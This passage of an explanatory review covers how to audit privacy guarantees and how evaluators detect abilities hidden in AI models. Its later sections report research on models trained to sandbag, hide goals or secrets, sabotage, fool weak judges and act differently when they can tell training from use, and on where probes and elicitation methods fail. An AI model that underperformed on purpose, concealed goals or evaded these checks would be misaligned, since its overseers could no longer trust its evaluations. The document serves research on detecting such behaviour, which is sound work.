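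Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it, and δ is small enough to ignore. The attack flags 400 of the models trained with the canary and 50 of the others. These rates of 40% and 5% give a point estimate for ε of ln 8, or about 2.1. To reach 95% confidence overall, the auditor takes a 97.5% limit for each rate. The TPR is then at least 36.9% and the FPR at most 6.5%, so the auditor can certify only that ε is at least about 1.7.

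A perfect attack would flag all 1,000 models trained with the canary and none of the others. But the lower confidence limit on its true positive rate would still be 99.6%, and the upper limit on its false positive rate 0.37%, so the audit would certify an ε of only about 5.6. An algorithm with no privacy would get this figure, and one with an ε of 8 could easily get it too. A low figure may therefore reflect the size of the audit. The table shows how many trials a perfect attack would need to certify different values of ε with 95% confidence, assuming that δ is zero.

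| ε | Largest ratio of probabilities (e^ε) | Best accuracy at guessing a fair coin flip | Trials of each kind that a perfect attack needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 12 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 30 |
| 4 | 55 | 98.2% | 204 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | about 11,000 |

Real attacks make mistakes and need more trials than this.

### Why an audit may fall short of the proof

If the proof gives an upper bound of 8 on ε and the audit certifies a lower bound of 1, the auditor may have run too few trials or used a weak attack, or the proof may be loose. The two figures alone don't show which of these explains the gap.

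Simple arithmetic can sometimes show that an audit's design limited its result. In 2020, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea audited DP-SGD with canaries designed to be easy to detect. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, reran one of these audits on a small image classifier, with 1,000 models trained with the canary and 1,000 without. Where the proof gave an ε of 8, the original method certified 0.94 on average. Even a perfect attack would have certified only about 1.1 in this audit. The method uses half of the models to choose a threshold, which leaves 500 of each kind for the estimate, and it requires 99% confidence. It also inserts four copies of the canary, which are easier to detect than one, but the auditor then has to divide the result by four because differential privacy allows four records together to change a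 probability by a factor of up to e^(4ε).

In *Canaries in the Bank*, Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026) ran a million trials of each kind, which largely removed the problem of having too few. They audited Private Evolution, a method for producing synthetic text without training a model on private data. A server sends users a list of candidate texts, each user's device votes for the candidates closest to the user's own writing, and the method adds noise to the vote totals before the server can use them. The auditors planted a canary user and, in most versions of the attack, replaced about 1% of the candidates with texts designed to attract that user's votes. The proof allowed an ε of 1.695. On Yelp reviews, the audit certified 0.27 with the original candidates, 0.56 with the best attack that used natural text, and 1.11 when the canary user's records were random strings. Results on tweets were similar.

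An auditor who had tried only natural text might have concluded that the method leaks much less than the proof allows. Ordinary users may be safer than a user who writes random strings, because ordinary text resembles what other people write. But the guarantee is supposed to cover every user, however unusual. The remaining gap, between 1.11 and 1.695, is unexplained.

It is harder to show that a proof is loose. The usual proof for DP-SGD assumes that the attacker sees the model after every training step, but developers normally release only the final model. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) recounts how auditors tested whether this difference matters. Nasr and colleagues (2021) gave their attack all the intermediate models and a worst-case dataset, and measured as much leakage as the proof allows. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues got the same result with ordinary datasets. But auditors who used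 only the final model generally measured less leakage than the proof allows. Some researchers conjectured that withholding the intermediate models gives extra privacy, and that a better proof would show it.

Annamalai disproved the general form of this conjecture with a counterexample. The proof for DP-SGD holds for any loss function, which is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Annamalai designed a loss function that makes each training step calculate how much evidence the latest update gives that the canary is present, and add it to a running total stored in the higher digits of the weight. The final model then contains essentially all the evidence from the intermediate models. In 5,000 runs with the canary and 5,000 without, the estimated leakage matched the proof's upper bound at values of ε from 1 to 10.

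Nobody would train a useful model with this loss function, and Annamalai leaves open whether a tighter proof is possible for the loss functions people use. Still, several teams had searched for the missing leakage without finding it, and their failures were misleading evidence about the broad claim covering all loss functions.

### When the audit exceeds the proof

If the certified lower bound is above the proved upper bound, something is wrong. Tramèr and colleagues found such a case in Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD. Its developers had reported 98.9% accuracy at recognising handwritten digits with an ε of only 0.21, about 30 times better than the state of the art.

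The auditors made a canary by mislabeling a digit image and drawing a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They trained 100,000 models on the 60,000 training images plus the canary, and another 100,000 without the canary. Their attack flagged 4,922 models in the first group and 174 in the second. The true-positive rate was about 28 times the false-positive rate, whereas an ε of 0.21 allows a ratio of only about 1.23. Even with extremely cautious confidence limits, ε had to be above 2.79. The attack missed 95% of the models trained with the canary, but this didn't matter because it so rarely flagged a model trained without it.

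The fault was in the code, which divided by the batch size when calculating how much noise to add, although an earlier step already accounted for it. The batch size was 4,096, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. The developers accepted the finding and began correcting the code. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier implementations with very similar mistakes. They estimate that 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claimed ε with 99% confidence, which would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor.

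The auditors chose this canary because it leaked the most of the 25 images they tried. They note that if it had not exposed a violation, that would not have confirmed the model's privacy, because the guarantee covers every possible canary. In their review of the field, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025) write instead that if an audit fails to refute a guarantee, programmers and clients can be assured that the guarantee holds at some level of confidence.

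Tramèr and colleagues are right about this. The confidence level limits how often an audit will flag correct code, but it doesn't limit how often faulty code will pass. Suppose a developer claims an ε of 1, but a bug raises the true value to 8. The audit that Dorseuil and colleagues reran would usually certify a lower bound of less than 1 and raise no alarm. Annamalai and colleagues themselves say later in the review that an audit is not very useful for finding bugs if it passes code that leaks twice as much as the proof allows. To reassure anyone, an auditor would need a positive control, such as code with a deliberate bug that causes a violation of the size that matters.

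### Auditing in a single training run

It is feasible to train thousands of models on handwritten digits, but not to train thousands of large language models. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues cut the number of training runs needed for an audit to two by auditing each step of DP-SGD separately, which requires access to the intermediate models. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) showed how to audit with a single run.

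Their auditor prepares many canaries and flips a separate coin for each to decide whether to include it. After training a single model, the auditor scores every canary, guesses "included" for those with the highest scores and "excluded" for those with the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest. Other researchers had already tried attacking many canaries at once, but their statistics treated the guesses as independent, which they are not when they all come from the same model. Steinke and colleagues proved that the method is valid anyway. If δ is zero, the number of right guesses is no more likely to be high than if each guess were independently right with probability

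e^ε / (e^ε + 1).

Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and 90 are right. The point estimate of ε is ln(90/10), or about 2.2. The auditor then finds the largest ε at which the chance of 90 or more right guesses is at most 5%. That value, about 1.6, is what the auditor can certify.

In an experiment on a standard set of small photographs, Steinke and colleagues certified that ε was at least 1.8, while the proof gave an upper bound of 4, even though their attack used all the intermediate models. The number of guesses also limits the ε that an audit can certify. An auditor who guesses correctly for all of 5,000 canaries can certify an ε of only about 7.4.

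### What a single run can miss

Adding more canaries does not always close the gap. In *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026) explain why with three simple algorithms. None provides any differential privacy, so the true ε is infinite in each case, yet a one-run auditor does little better than chance.

The Name-and-Shame algorithm picks one record at random and publishes it. An auditor who has randomised whether each of 1,000 records is included learns for certain about one of them and nothing about the other 999. One right guess is not evidence of a leak, because a coin toss would be right half the time. Any further guesses would be blind, which moves the accuracy back towards 50%. The same problem occurs, to a lesser degree, whenever an algorithm protects most people well and a few people badly.

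The All-or-Nothing algorithm publishes the entire dataset with some small probability and otherwise publishes nothing. If that probability is 1%, a one-run audit has a 99% chance of getting a blank output. An auditor who ran the algorithm 1,000 times would almost certainly see the dataset published at least once. Keinan and colleagues note that this weakness affects any auditing method that runs the algorithm only a few times.

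XOR takes a list of ones and zeros and outputs only whether the number of ones is odd or even. Anyone who knows every entry but one can work out the missing entry, and differential privacy is meant to protect against this kind of attacker. But the one-run auditor chooses all the entries at random and has to guess them from the output alone. If there are more than two entries, the auditor learns nothing about any particular entry from the output and guesses with 50% accuracy. Keinan and colleagues call this problem interference.

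They prove that an ideal one-run audit falls short only in these ways. Such an audit can approach the true ε only if the algorithm often leaks as much as it ever could, in a way the auditor can trace to individual records. A conventional audit with many runs does not have this limitation, because for any algorithm it would eventually approach the true ε on some pair of datasets.

Like XOR, DP-SGD combines many examples before the auditor can observe the result, in this case by adding their gradients together. Keinan and colleagues conclude that interference is still a serious obstacle to auditing DP-SGD in one run. Annamalai and colleagues are more optimistic, saying that the fundamental obstacles identified so far do not particularly limit audits of DP-SGD. One way to reduce interference is to insert artificial gradients that each change a different weight, as Dorseuil and colleagues did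 when they reran Steinke and colleagues' audit. This keeps the canaries apart, but it bypasses the code that would normally compute the gradients. Annamalai and colleagues warn that audits which modify the training process in such ways may miss a large class of bugs.

### Attempts to close the gap

Two papers led by Zihang Xiang derive stronger bounds from the same guesses. The first, *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2025), treats each coin flip as a bit sent through a noisy channel. If the auditor can recover the bits with few errors, the channel cannot be as noisy as the privacy claim requires. Its bounds matched the proof for several simple algorithms, including one that adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to a result. For DP-SGD, Annamalai and colleagues report that the best one-run audit in their review, which used this approach, reached about 4.5 where the proof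 gave 8.

The later paper, *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), addresses a weakness in the first, whose tight results hold only when the guesses are independent. Auditors usually keep only their most confident guesses, and Xiang and colleagues argue that they should analyse these as the extremes of a ranked list. With this change, they report tight one-run results for the subsampled Gaussian mechanism, which adds noise to a total computed from a random sample of the records. A step of DP-SGD has the same form, but a full training run combines many such steps.

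Both papers describe privacy with a curve that gives the lowest false-negative rate an attacker can achieve at each false-positive rate. This curve is more informative than a single pair of ε and δ, and using it is a major reason recent audits are tighter. But an auditor typically assumes that the curve belongs to a particular family, finds which members the data rule out, and converts the result into ε. If the algorithm's real curve has a different shape, the converted ε may not be a valid lower bound. Annamalai and colleagues criticize several papers for reporting results in terms of ε and δ when the audit tested one of these curve-based guarantees.

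*Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) proposes using the canaries' scores directly, because turning each score into a yes-or-no guess discards information. The method relies on the scores being approximately Gaussian and gives tighter results than earlier one-run audits.

*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) addresses models that the auditor cannot retrain. The auditor has to compare records that happened to be in the training data with records that were not. Ordinary audits are valid because a coin flip decides which canaries go in, so the two groups do not differ systematically in any other way. Without the coin flip, the excluded records may be newer, and an attack could separate them by date without detecting any leak. The method tries to correct for such differences, but if the correction is incomplete, the estimate of leakage can be too high as well as too low.

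### When the lower bound is not valid

Auditors can also overstate what they have found. An attack needs a threshold, and many auditors have tried several on the same set of results and reported whichever gave the highest ε. The usual confidence limits do not account for this selection, which favors thresholds that happen to look better than they are.

Dorseuil and colleagues measured the effect in simulations where they knew the true leakage. A 95% lower bound should exceed the true leakage in at most 5% of audits. When they chose the best threshold after looking at the results, the bound was too high in up to 19.4% of audits. Collecting more data made the problem worse. An auditor who works this way could wrongly report a fault in correct code in almost one audit out of five.

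The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one part of the data and calculate the bound on the rest. Tramèr and colleagues did this by discarding the models they had used to choose their canary and threshold. However, this wastes data. Dorseuil and colleagues recommend splitting the data into five parts, using each part in turn to choose the threshold for the other four, and reporting the best of the five bounds after tightening the confidence level to allow for picking the best. They reran six published audits and recalculated the bounds with this and other valid methods. The table gives their average bounds for three of the audits.

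| Audit | ε from the proof | Bound by the original method | Best bound by a valid method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) | 4 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) | 8 | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| Nasr and colleagues (2023) | 4 | 3.11 | 1.84 |
| Nasr and colleagues (2023) | 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 |
| Steinke and colleagues | 4 | 2.04 | 1.67 |
| Steinke and colleagues | 8 | 3.57 | 3.09 |

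Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea had already used a valid method, so the newer methods only tightened their bounds. Correcting the other two audits reduced their certified leakage by between 13% and 41%. The correction changes the conclusion from the audit by Nasr and colleagues, because at a proved ε of 4, the original method makes the proof look nearly tight, while the valid bound is less than half of what the proof allows.

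The drop does not mean that the algorithms are more private than people thought. Dorseuil and colleagues point out that the valid methods are all conservative, which accounts for part of the drop; the original bias does not explain all of it. They suggest treating the uncorrected figures as informative estimates of leakage, but not as certified lower bounds.

### Whether any audit gives more than a lower bound

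All the methods so far depend on how well an attack guesses. In *Auditing Differential Privacy Guarantees Using Density Estimation*, Koskela and Mohammadi (2024) try to measure the leakage more directly. An attack with one threshold sorts the scores into two bins, but they use many bins and compare how often the score lands in each one with and without the canary. For the subsampled Gaussian mechanism, a single threshold does not recover the full privacy curve, but their histograms reproduced it closely from 100,000 samples with the canary and 100,000 without, using no information about the noise.

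This is still a lower bound in principle, because sorting scores into bins can hide differences but not create them. Koskela and Mohammadi derive confidence intervals for the estimate, but these are wide. With 100,000 samples of each kind and 100 bins, their formula gives a margin of about 0.12 on the value of δ at ε = 1, whereas the δ that developers promise is closer to 0.00001. They also acknowledge that their confidence bound for the whole curve is not strictly rigorous, though they expect the error to be small. Annamalai and colleagues cite six other papers that give no interval, including one that infers privacy from the variance of the outputs. An estimate without an interval may be above or below the true leakage, so it is not a bound in either direction.

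Even a narrow and rigorous interval would describe only one canary, one dataset and one way of scoring the model, whereas the ε in the definition is a maximum over all canaries, datasets and scoring methods. Gilbert and McMillan's impossibility result from the previous section means that no amount of sampling can certify that maximum for an algorithm the auditor knows nothing about. Keinan and colleagues show that conventional audits eventually approach the true ε, but they assume that the auditor has found the worst pair of datasets. Without that pair, more runs reduce only the sampling error.

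A trustworthy upper bound therefore has to come from a proof. If an auditor then certifies a lower bound close to the proved upper bound, the true ε is known within a small range, provided that the code matches the proof. For DP-SGD, auditors have come closest to matching the proved bound by using the intermediate models from training, which outsiders almost never have.

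## Experiments on models with deliberately hidden abilities

Capability evaluators have no proven upper bound to compare their results with, but they can test their methods on planted secrets. Researchers hide an ability, a fact or a goal in a model, give the model to people or software without the method for bringing it out, and count how often the search succeeds. Like canaries in a privacy audit, this measures detection power directly, at least for that kind of secret.

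### Locking an ability behind a password

Much of this work uses password-locked models, which Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They fine-tuned models to do their best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. An evaluator without the password sees only the weaker performance. The researchers can supply the password to check that the ability is still there, which nobody can do with an ordinary model that fails a test.

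The design depends on the difference between having an ability and showing it. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the ability itself. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. An ability is hidden from evaluators if they don't know a prompt that works.

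Researchers often report how much of the hidden performance a technique restores:

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

If a model solves 20% of problems when locked and 70% with the password, a technique that raises its locked score to 60% has recovered 80% of the hidden performance. Two techniques with the same average recovery can detect the hidden ability in different numbers of models. One that restores 80% of the hidden performance in each of ten models would reveal the ability in all of them, while one that restores everything in eight models and nothing in two would miss it in two.

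Greenblatt and colleagues tried to unlock their models without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer is only a letter and gives the model little to learn from. Demonstrations from one subject also tended to unlock others, even when the researchers had used a different password for each.

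Poor demonstrations were much less useful. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on a weaker model's answers, it outperformed the weaker model but often still scored far below what it achieved with the password. They note that this weakens the conclusions of an evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The problem is likely to get worse as models improve, because evaluators may have nobody who can demonstrate work as good as the model's best.

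An evaluator who can recognise good answers but not write them can use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. This method recovered most of the hidden performance in writing code and explaining bugs, but did worse in mathematics. The locked model imitated a model that was very bad at it, so it seldom produced a correct solution to reinforce. Reinforcement learning recovered nothing when the researchers locked a model into producing random text.

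### When every teacher is weaker than the model

Ryd and colleagues (2026) tested whether weak supervisors can recover a hidden ability. They trained a model to give plausible but wrong answers in up to 90% of cases when its instructions told it to sandbag, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*. They then used much weaker models as teachers and judges to try to restore its performance on olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming.

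Fine-tuning on one weak model's answers recovered 85% to 94% of the lost performance. With an even weaker teacher, recovery in mathematics fell to 40%. Reinforcement learning alone failed almost every time, because the sandbagging model learned to write wrong answers that convinced the weak judge. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning recovered 88% to 99%, even with the weaker teacher. According to the researchers, fine-tuning gets the model to attempt correct answers, which reinforcement learning can then reward.

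These results depended on the model being unable to tell training from real use. In another experiment, the researchers gave it clues that distinguished the two, and recovery with the weaker teacher fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. In some runs the model learned to answer correctly during training but kept its ability to sandbag afterwards. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model and sees no improvement therefore needs to know how good the demonstrations were and whether the model could tell it was being trained.

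### Harder locks

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared elicitation techniques on password-locked models and on models with a harder lock called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing when the password is missing. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) reports that in this comparison, activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity as it runs, largely failed on the circuit-broken models.

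Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, tried a wider set of techniques on the same models. Their own technique targets attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. They measured which heads' activity varied together when a model answered honestly and when it sandbagged, and picked out the heads that lost the most connections to their usual group. Then they trained small adjustments to those heads on correct demonstrations, without using the password. The table shows the accuracy each technique reached on a base model and on a version of it that its developer had tuned to follow instructions.

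| Technique | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, tuned | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer (prefilling) | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

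No technique worked best on all four models. An evaluator who gave the circuit-broken base model five worked examples would have measured 27% accuracy, while prefilling would have shown at least 61%. Prefilling had no such advantage on the tuned version with the same kind of lock. Fine-tuning did much worse on the password-locked models than Greenblatt and colleagues' results might suggest, and its accuracy varied widely between runs. Too few demonstrations may be part of the reason, because the benchmarks were multiple-choice and Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds of examples for that format.

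Tan and colleagues got better results with an even smaller intervention, but they needed more information. They recorded a model's internal activity on 40 questions in its locked and unlocked states, and calculated the average difference at each layer. Then they ran the locked model and, at a single layer, set its activity along the direction of that difference to the unlocked value. In 28 of 33 runs on models with simpler locks, this restored the ability, with a median recovery of 96%. It failed at every layer of the circuit-broken models, but those models recovered when the researchers inserted the internal activity that the password produces.

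Tan and colleagues have shown that a lock can hide an ability with a very small change in processing while leaving it almost intact. But their figures do not measure how likely a blind search is to detect such an ability, because an evaluator who could run the model unlocked would already know what it can do.

### The AI Security Institute's auditing game

Auditors in a blind search have to distinguish models that hide abilities from models that don't. Taylor, Black and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study led by the AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they performed below their real ability unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The other three were benign, though two of those had harmless habits that might look suspicious. A separate team of three or four auditors had to say which models were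 sandbagging, and on which tests. They also had a weaker model, known to be honest, for comparison.

In a trial game with simpler models, the auditors caught one of two sandbagging models by reading its answers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused no benign model. They did much worse in the final game. The table gives the probability of sandbagging that they assigned to each model, first after 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, and then after another 80 person-hours with permission.

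| Model | What it was | After 160 person-hours | After 80 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin would have given two or three correct answers on average. After the first phase, the auditors wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Their probabilities may be somewhat exaggerated, because the rules gave them credit for a catch only if they assigned it at least 90%, but their ranking of the models was also wrong.

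False alarms caused much of the trouble. The auditors tried many prompts, expecting a sandbagging model to improve more than an honest one. Yet benign models often improved as much or more, even with prompts unrelated to the task. One benign model, Yew, was a copy of the trusted comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors expected a model of its apparent size to be more capable, so they found its ordinary mistakes suspicious.

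The auditors also used probes of the models' internal activity to look for deception. The probes gave consistently high readings on Cedar, but they also responded to double negatives, which Baobab overused. The auditors knew this caused false alarms but had no clean way to correct for it. They did not trust the probes enough to act on them, and so missed their best evidence against Cedar.

Once they could train the models, the auditors fine-tuned all but Yew on a single correct solution to a test task and checked whether their scores improved. Cedar's scores rose above the level its password would have unlocked. The auditors ran out of time before trying this with a hacking task, the only kind on which Oak sandbagged. When Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, already knowing the answer, one demonstration raised Oak's hacking score by 35 percentage points.

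Training on other tasks had mixed results. For Cedar, a demonstration of a difficult science question raised the hacking score by 17 points. For Oak, demonstrations from other tasks did not raise the hacking score, and the auditors cut their probability that it was sandbagging from 93% to 49%, even though Oak was in fact sandbagging. They treated the result as evidence about Oak's hacking ability, but this training was unlikely to unlock an ability that Oak hid on only one kind of task.

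### Why removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it

One demonstration of the right task restored full performance in both sandbagging models, but it also improved some of the benign ones. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on the science test, and the trusted comparison model gained 10 on a set of reasoning problems. Most models then played tic-tac-toe almost perfectly, because their opponent always made the same moves and they could copy the winning game from the demonstration.

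An evaluator who wants to remove sandbagging only has to make sure that no model ends up performing below its ability, and it doesn't matter if honest models improve too. Detecting sandbagging requires working out why a score rose, and the size of the rise is not a reliable guide. Training raised Oak's score by 35 points, but its password unlocked only 13, so the training must have done more than undo the lock.

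Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the test task without waiting for evidence of sandbagging. This is sensible for judging how dangerous a model could be, since the score after training is what matters, whether or not the earlier shortfall was deliberate. It doesn't help a developer who needs to know whether the model can be trusted. The training also requires at least one correct demonstration, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research.

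The evidence for the method is also limited, because it succeeded on every sandbagging model in the final game but there were only two. If they were independent examples of a larger class, this result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a method that works on only 22% of that class. Both came from the same original model, so even this calculation overstates the evidence. Taylor and colleagues say that their game, which had ten models and one team of auditors, cannot provide reliable detection rates.

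### Finding secrets and goals with different kinds of access

Other experiments hide a fact or a goal instead of a skill. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a piece of information while denying they had it. One model gave hints about a secret word, one followed encoded instructions, and one tailored its advice to the user's gender. A small language model, acting as auditor, then tried to guess the secret.

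The best techniques needed no access to the models' internals. The researchers wrote the beginning of a model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue, or had it write the user's next message. This way, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the instructions and the user's gender, but rarely on the secret word. It succeeded notably more often on the word when the researchers also asked for it in another language. Techniques that read the model's internal activity helped less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case there may be nothing to read at that moment.

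In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a larger scale. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

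| Tools available to the agent | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus control over how the model's text begins | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same controls, with another model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Better access did not reliably improve results. Some tools that read internal activity helped with the easiest models, but on average these tools slightly lowered success on the models trained most strongly against confessing. Part of the problem was how the agent used its tools. In two-thirds of the runs where it could generate text outside the chat format, it never tried to. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they did not have, which sent the agent after false leads. Readers of an audit report may therefore learn little about how strong the search was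 from a list of the tools available to the tester.

The agent's success depended about as much on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the hidden behaviour as on which tools the agent used. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

An auditor can use rates like these in Bayes' rule. If the auditor starts with a 30% probability that a model has a hidden behaviour of this kind, and the agent never raises a false alarm, one failed run would lower that probability to 22% with chat only, or 15% with the best tool. At the average success rate for the hardest type of model, it would still be 25%. False alarms would make these drops smaller, but *AuditBench* cannot show how common they are, because every one of its models has a hidden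 behaviour.

Repeating the same search may not help much, because the agent found some behaviours almost every time and others almost never. With chat only, it identified concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, while on one type of model it identified opposition to AI regulation in one of 16. At that rate, five runs would miss the opposition to regulation 72% of the time, compared with 11% if every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success. With a tool that translates internal activity into plain language, the agent found the opposition in 14 of 16 runs.

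People have done better when the hidden goal was easier to see. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier game by Marks and colleagues (2025), in which three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company's work but did not train them to conceal it. An AI agent generated about 2,100 test conversations per model. Using these, an auditor identified all three saboteurs and cleared two benign models within two hours.

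The AI agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. The agent had correctly flagged sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but its overall reports omitted these findings, and the two models' average scores did not stand out because even the benign models often behaved erratically. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. A summary can therefore report no sabotage even when the search behind it found some.

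### Whether planted abilities resemble natural ones

All these detection rates are for secrets that researchers planted. They apply to ordinary models only if naturally hidden abilities are about as hard to find, and there are reasons to expect that natural ones could be easier or harder to find than planted ones.

Narrow training can leave traces in a model's internal activity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal activity of 33 specially trained models with that of the originals on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. The differences often revealed what the training had been about. An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models. Adding unrelated text to the training data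 removed most of the traces, though the researchers could not rule out other problems. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues had not added unrelated conversations to the training data of two of their models, which made techniques that read internal activity look unrealistically effective on the secret-word model.

Locks that researchers add at the end of training may also be unusually shallow. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models that had learned to hide an ability from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that learned to hide it later, although the number was still small. They add that their locked models had practised the hidden skill specifically, which may make it easier to bring out than an ability learned incidentally. A natural failure to show an ability might also depend on context in far more complicated ways than a simple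 password rule does.

The auditing game, however, used models built to defeat auditors. Taylor and colleagues point out that this setup represents a malicious developer, and that sandbagging that arises by accident may be easier to catch. Their models had learned directly when to underperform, whereas a model that had to work this out for itself might reveal its plan in its written reasoning. But a model capable of such planning might also resist elicitation in ways that a password-locked model does not.

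Abilities may most often stay hidden because a model lacks a suitable tool or because nobody has found a good way to organise its work, rather than because anyone concealed them. Greenblatt and colleagues say that password-locked models are not meant to measure what tools or extensive further training could add. An evaluator whose technique unlocks every password-locked model could therefore still get much less out of a model than a determined user would with better software.

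In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue that many planted secrets are too easy to uncover to make informative tests. If a few turns of conversation can get a model to reveal its secret, a technique's success on that model is weak evidence of how it would do on a more capable one. In their comparison, further training brought out the hidden ability in three of four earlier designs. They built a model that conceals software flaws only when a weaker supervisor would probably miss them too, and that resists both prompting and some kinds of training.

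Training a model to hide an ability more securely may also damage that ability. An elicitation technique would then fail because there was nothing left to find. Finke and colleagues check for this by looking for the correct answer in the model's private reasoning, which the people trying to elicit the ability cannot see. Without such a check, researchers who fail to elicit a hidden ability cannot tell whether the model has it, just as they cannot with an ordinary model.

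## Negative findings retested with stronger methods

In a retest, researchers use a better method to look for something that earlier testers failed to find. Retests give more direct evidence about real negative findings than experiments with planted secrets, which cannot show how often those findings are wrong. Retests have overturned negative findings about privacy, unlearning and hacking ability, and they often reveal what was wrong with the original search.

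### Privacy defences that protect the average record

Differential privacy usually reduces accuracy, so researchers have proposed defences that lack a proof of privacy but seem to withstand attacks. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, retested five of them on image classifiers and found about ten times as much leakage as the usual evaluations do.

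Those evaluations average over all the records. A strong attack on an undefended classifier trained on small photographs identified only 4% of the training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Aerni and colleagues then used 20,000 such models to calculate the identification rate for each image separately, and for the most exposed image it was 99.9%. The images most at risk were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land. Averaging obscures the risk to these images, and a developer could lower the average further by adding ordinary images to the training set, without making anyone's data safer.

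Training 20,000 models for each defence was impractical, so the researchers trained 64 and planted 500 canary records designed to be as exposed as the most vulnerable real ones. They also adapted the standard attack, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which trains reference models with and without a record, then checks which group the target model resembles in its confidence on that record. One defence, HAMP, randomises the confidence scores that users see, and LiRA identified only 2.1% of the training records when HAMP was used. The researchers ignored the scores and instead checked whether the model correctly classified 18 slightly altered copies of each image. This nearly tripled the success rate, even before they used the canaries.

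| Defence | Intended protection | Canaries | Canaries identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Randomises confidence scores | Mislabelled images | About 30–70% |
| RelaxLoss | Keeps training error above a set level | Mislabelled images | About 30–70% |
| DFKD | Trains the final model only on synthetic images | Mislabelled images | 72% |
| SELENA | Copies only the answers of models that have not seen the image | Mislabelled images with a duplicate | 53% |
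| Self-supervised learning | Learns mostly without labels | Images from another dataset | Up to 65% |

Data-free knowledge distillation (DFKD) looked like one of the most private defences on average, but it was the second worst when tested on canaries. Some researchers had argued that it was private by comparing the synthetic images with the training images by eye.

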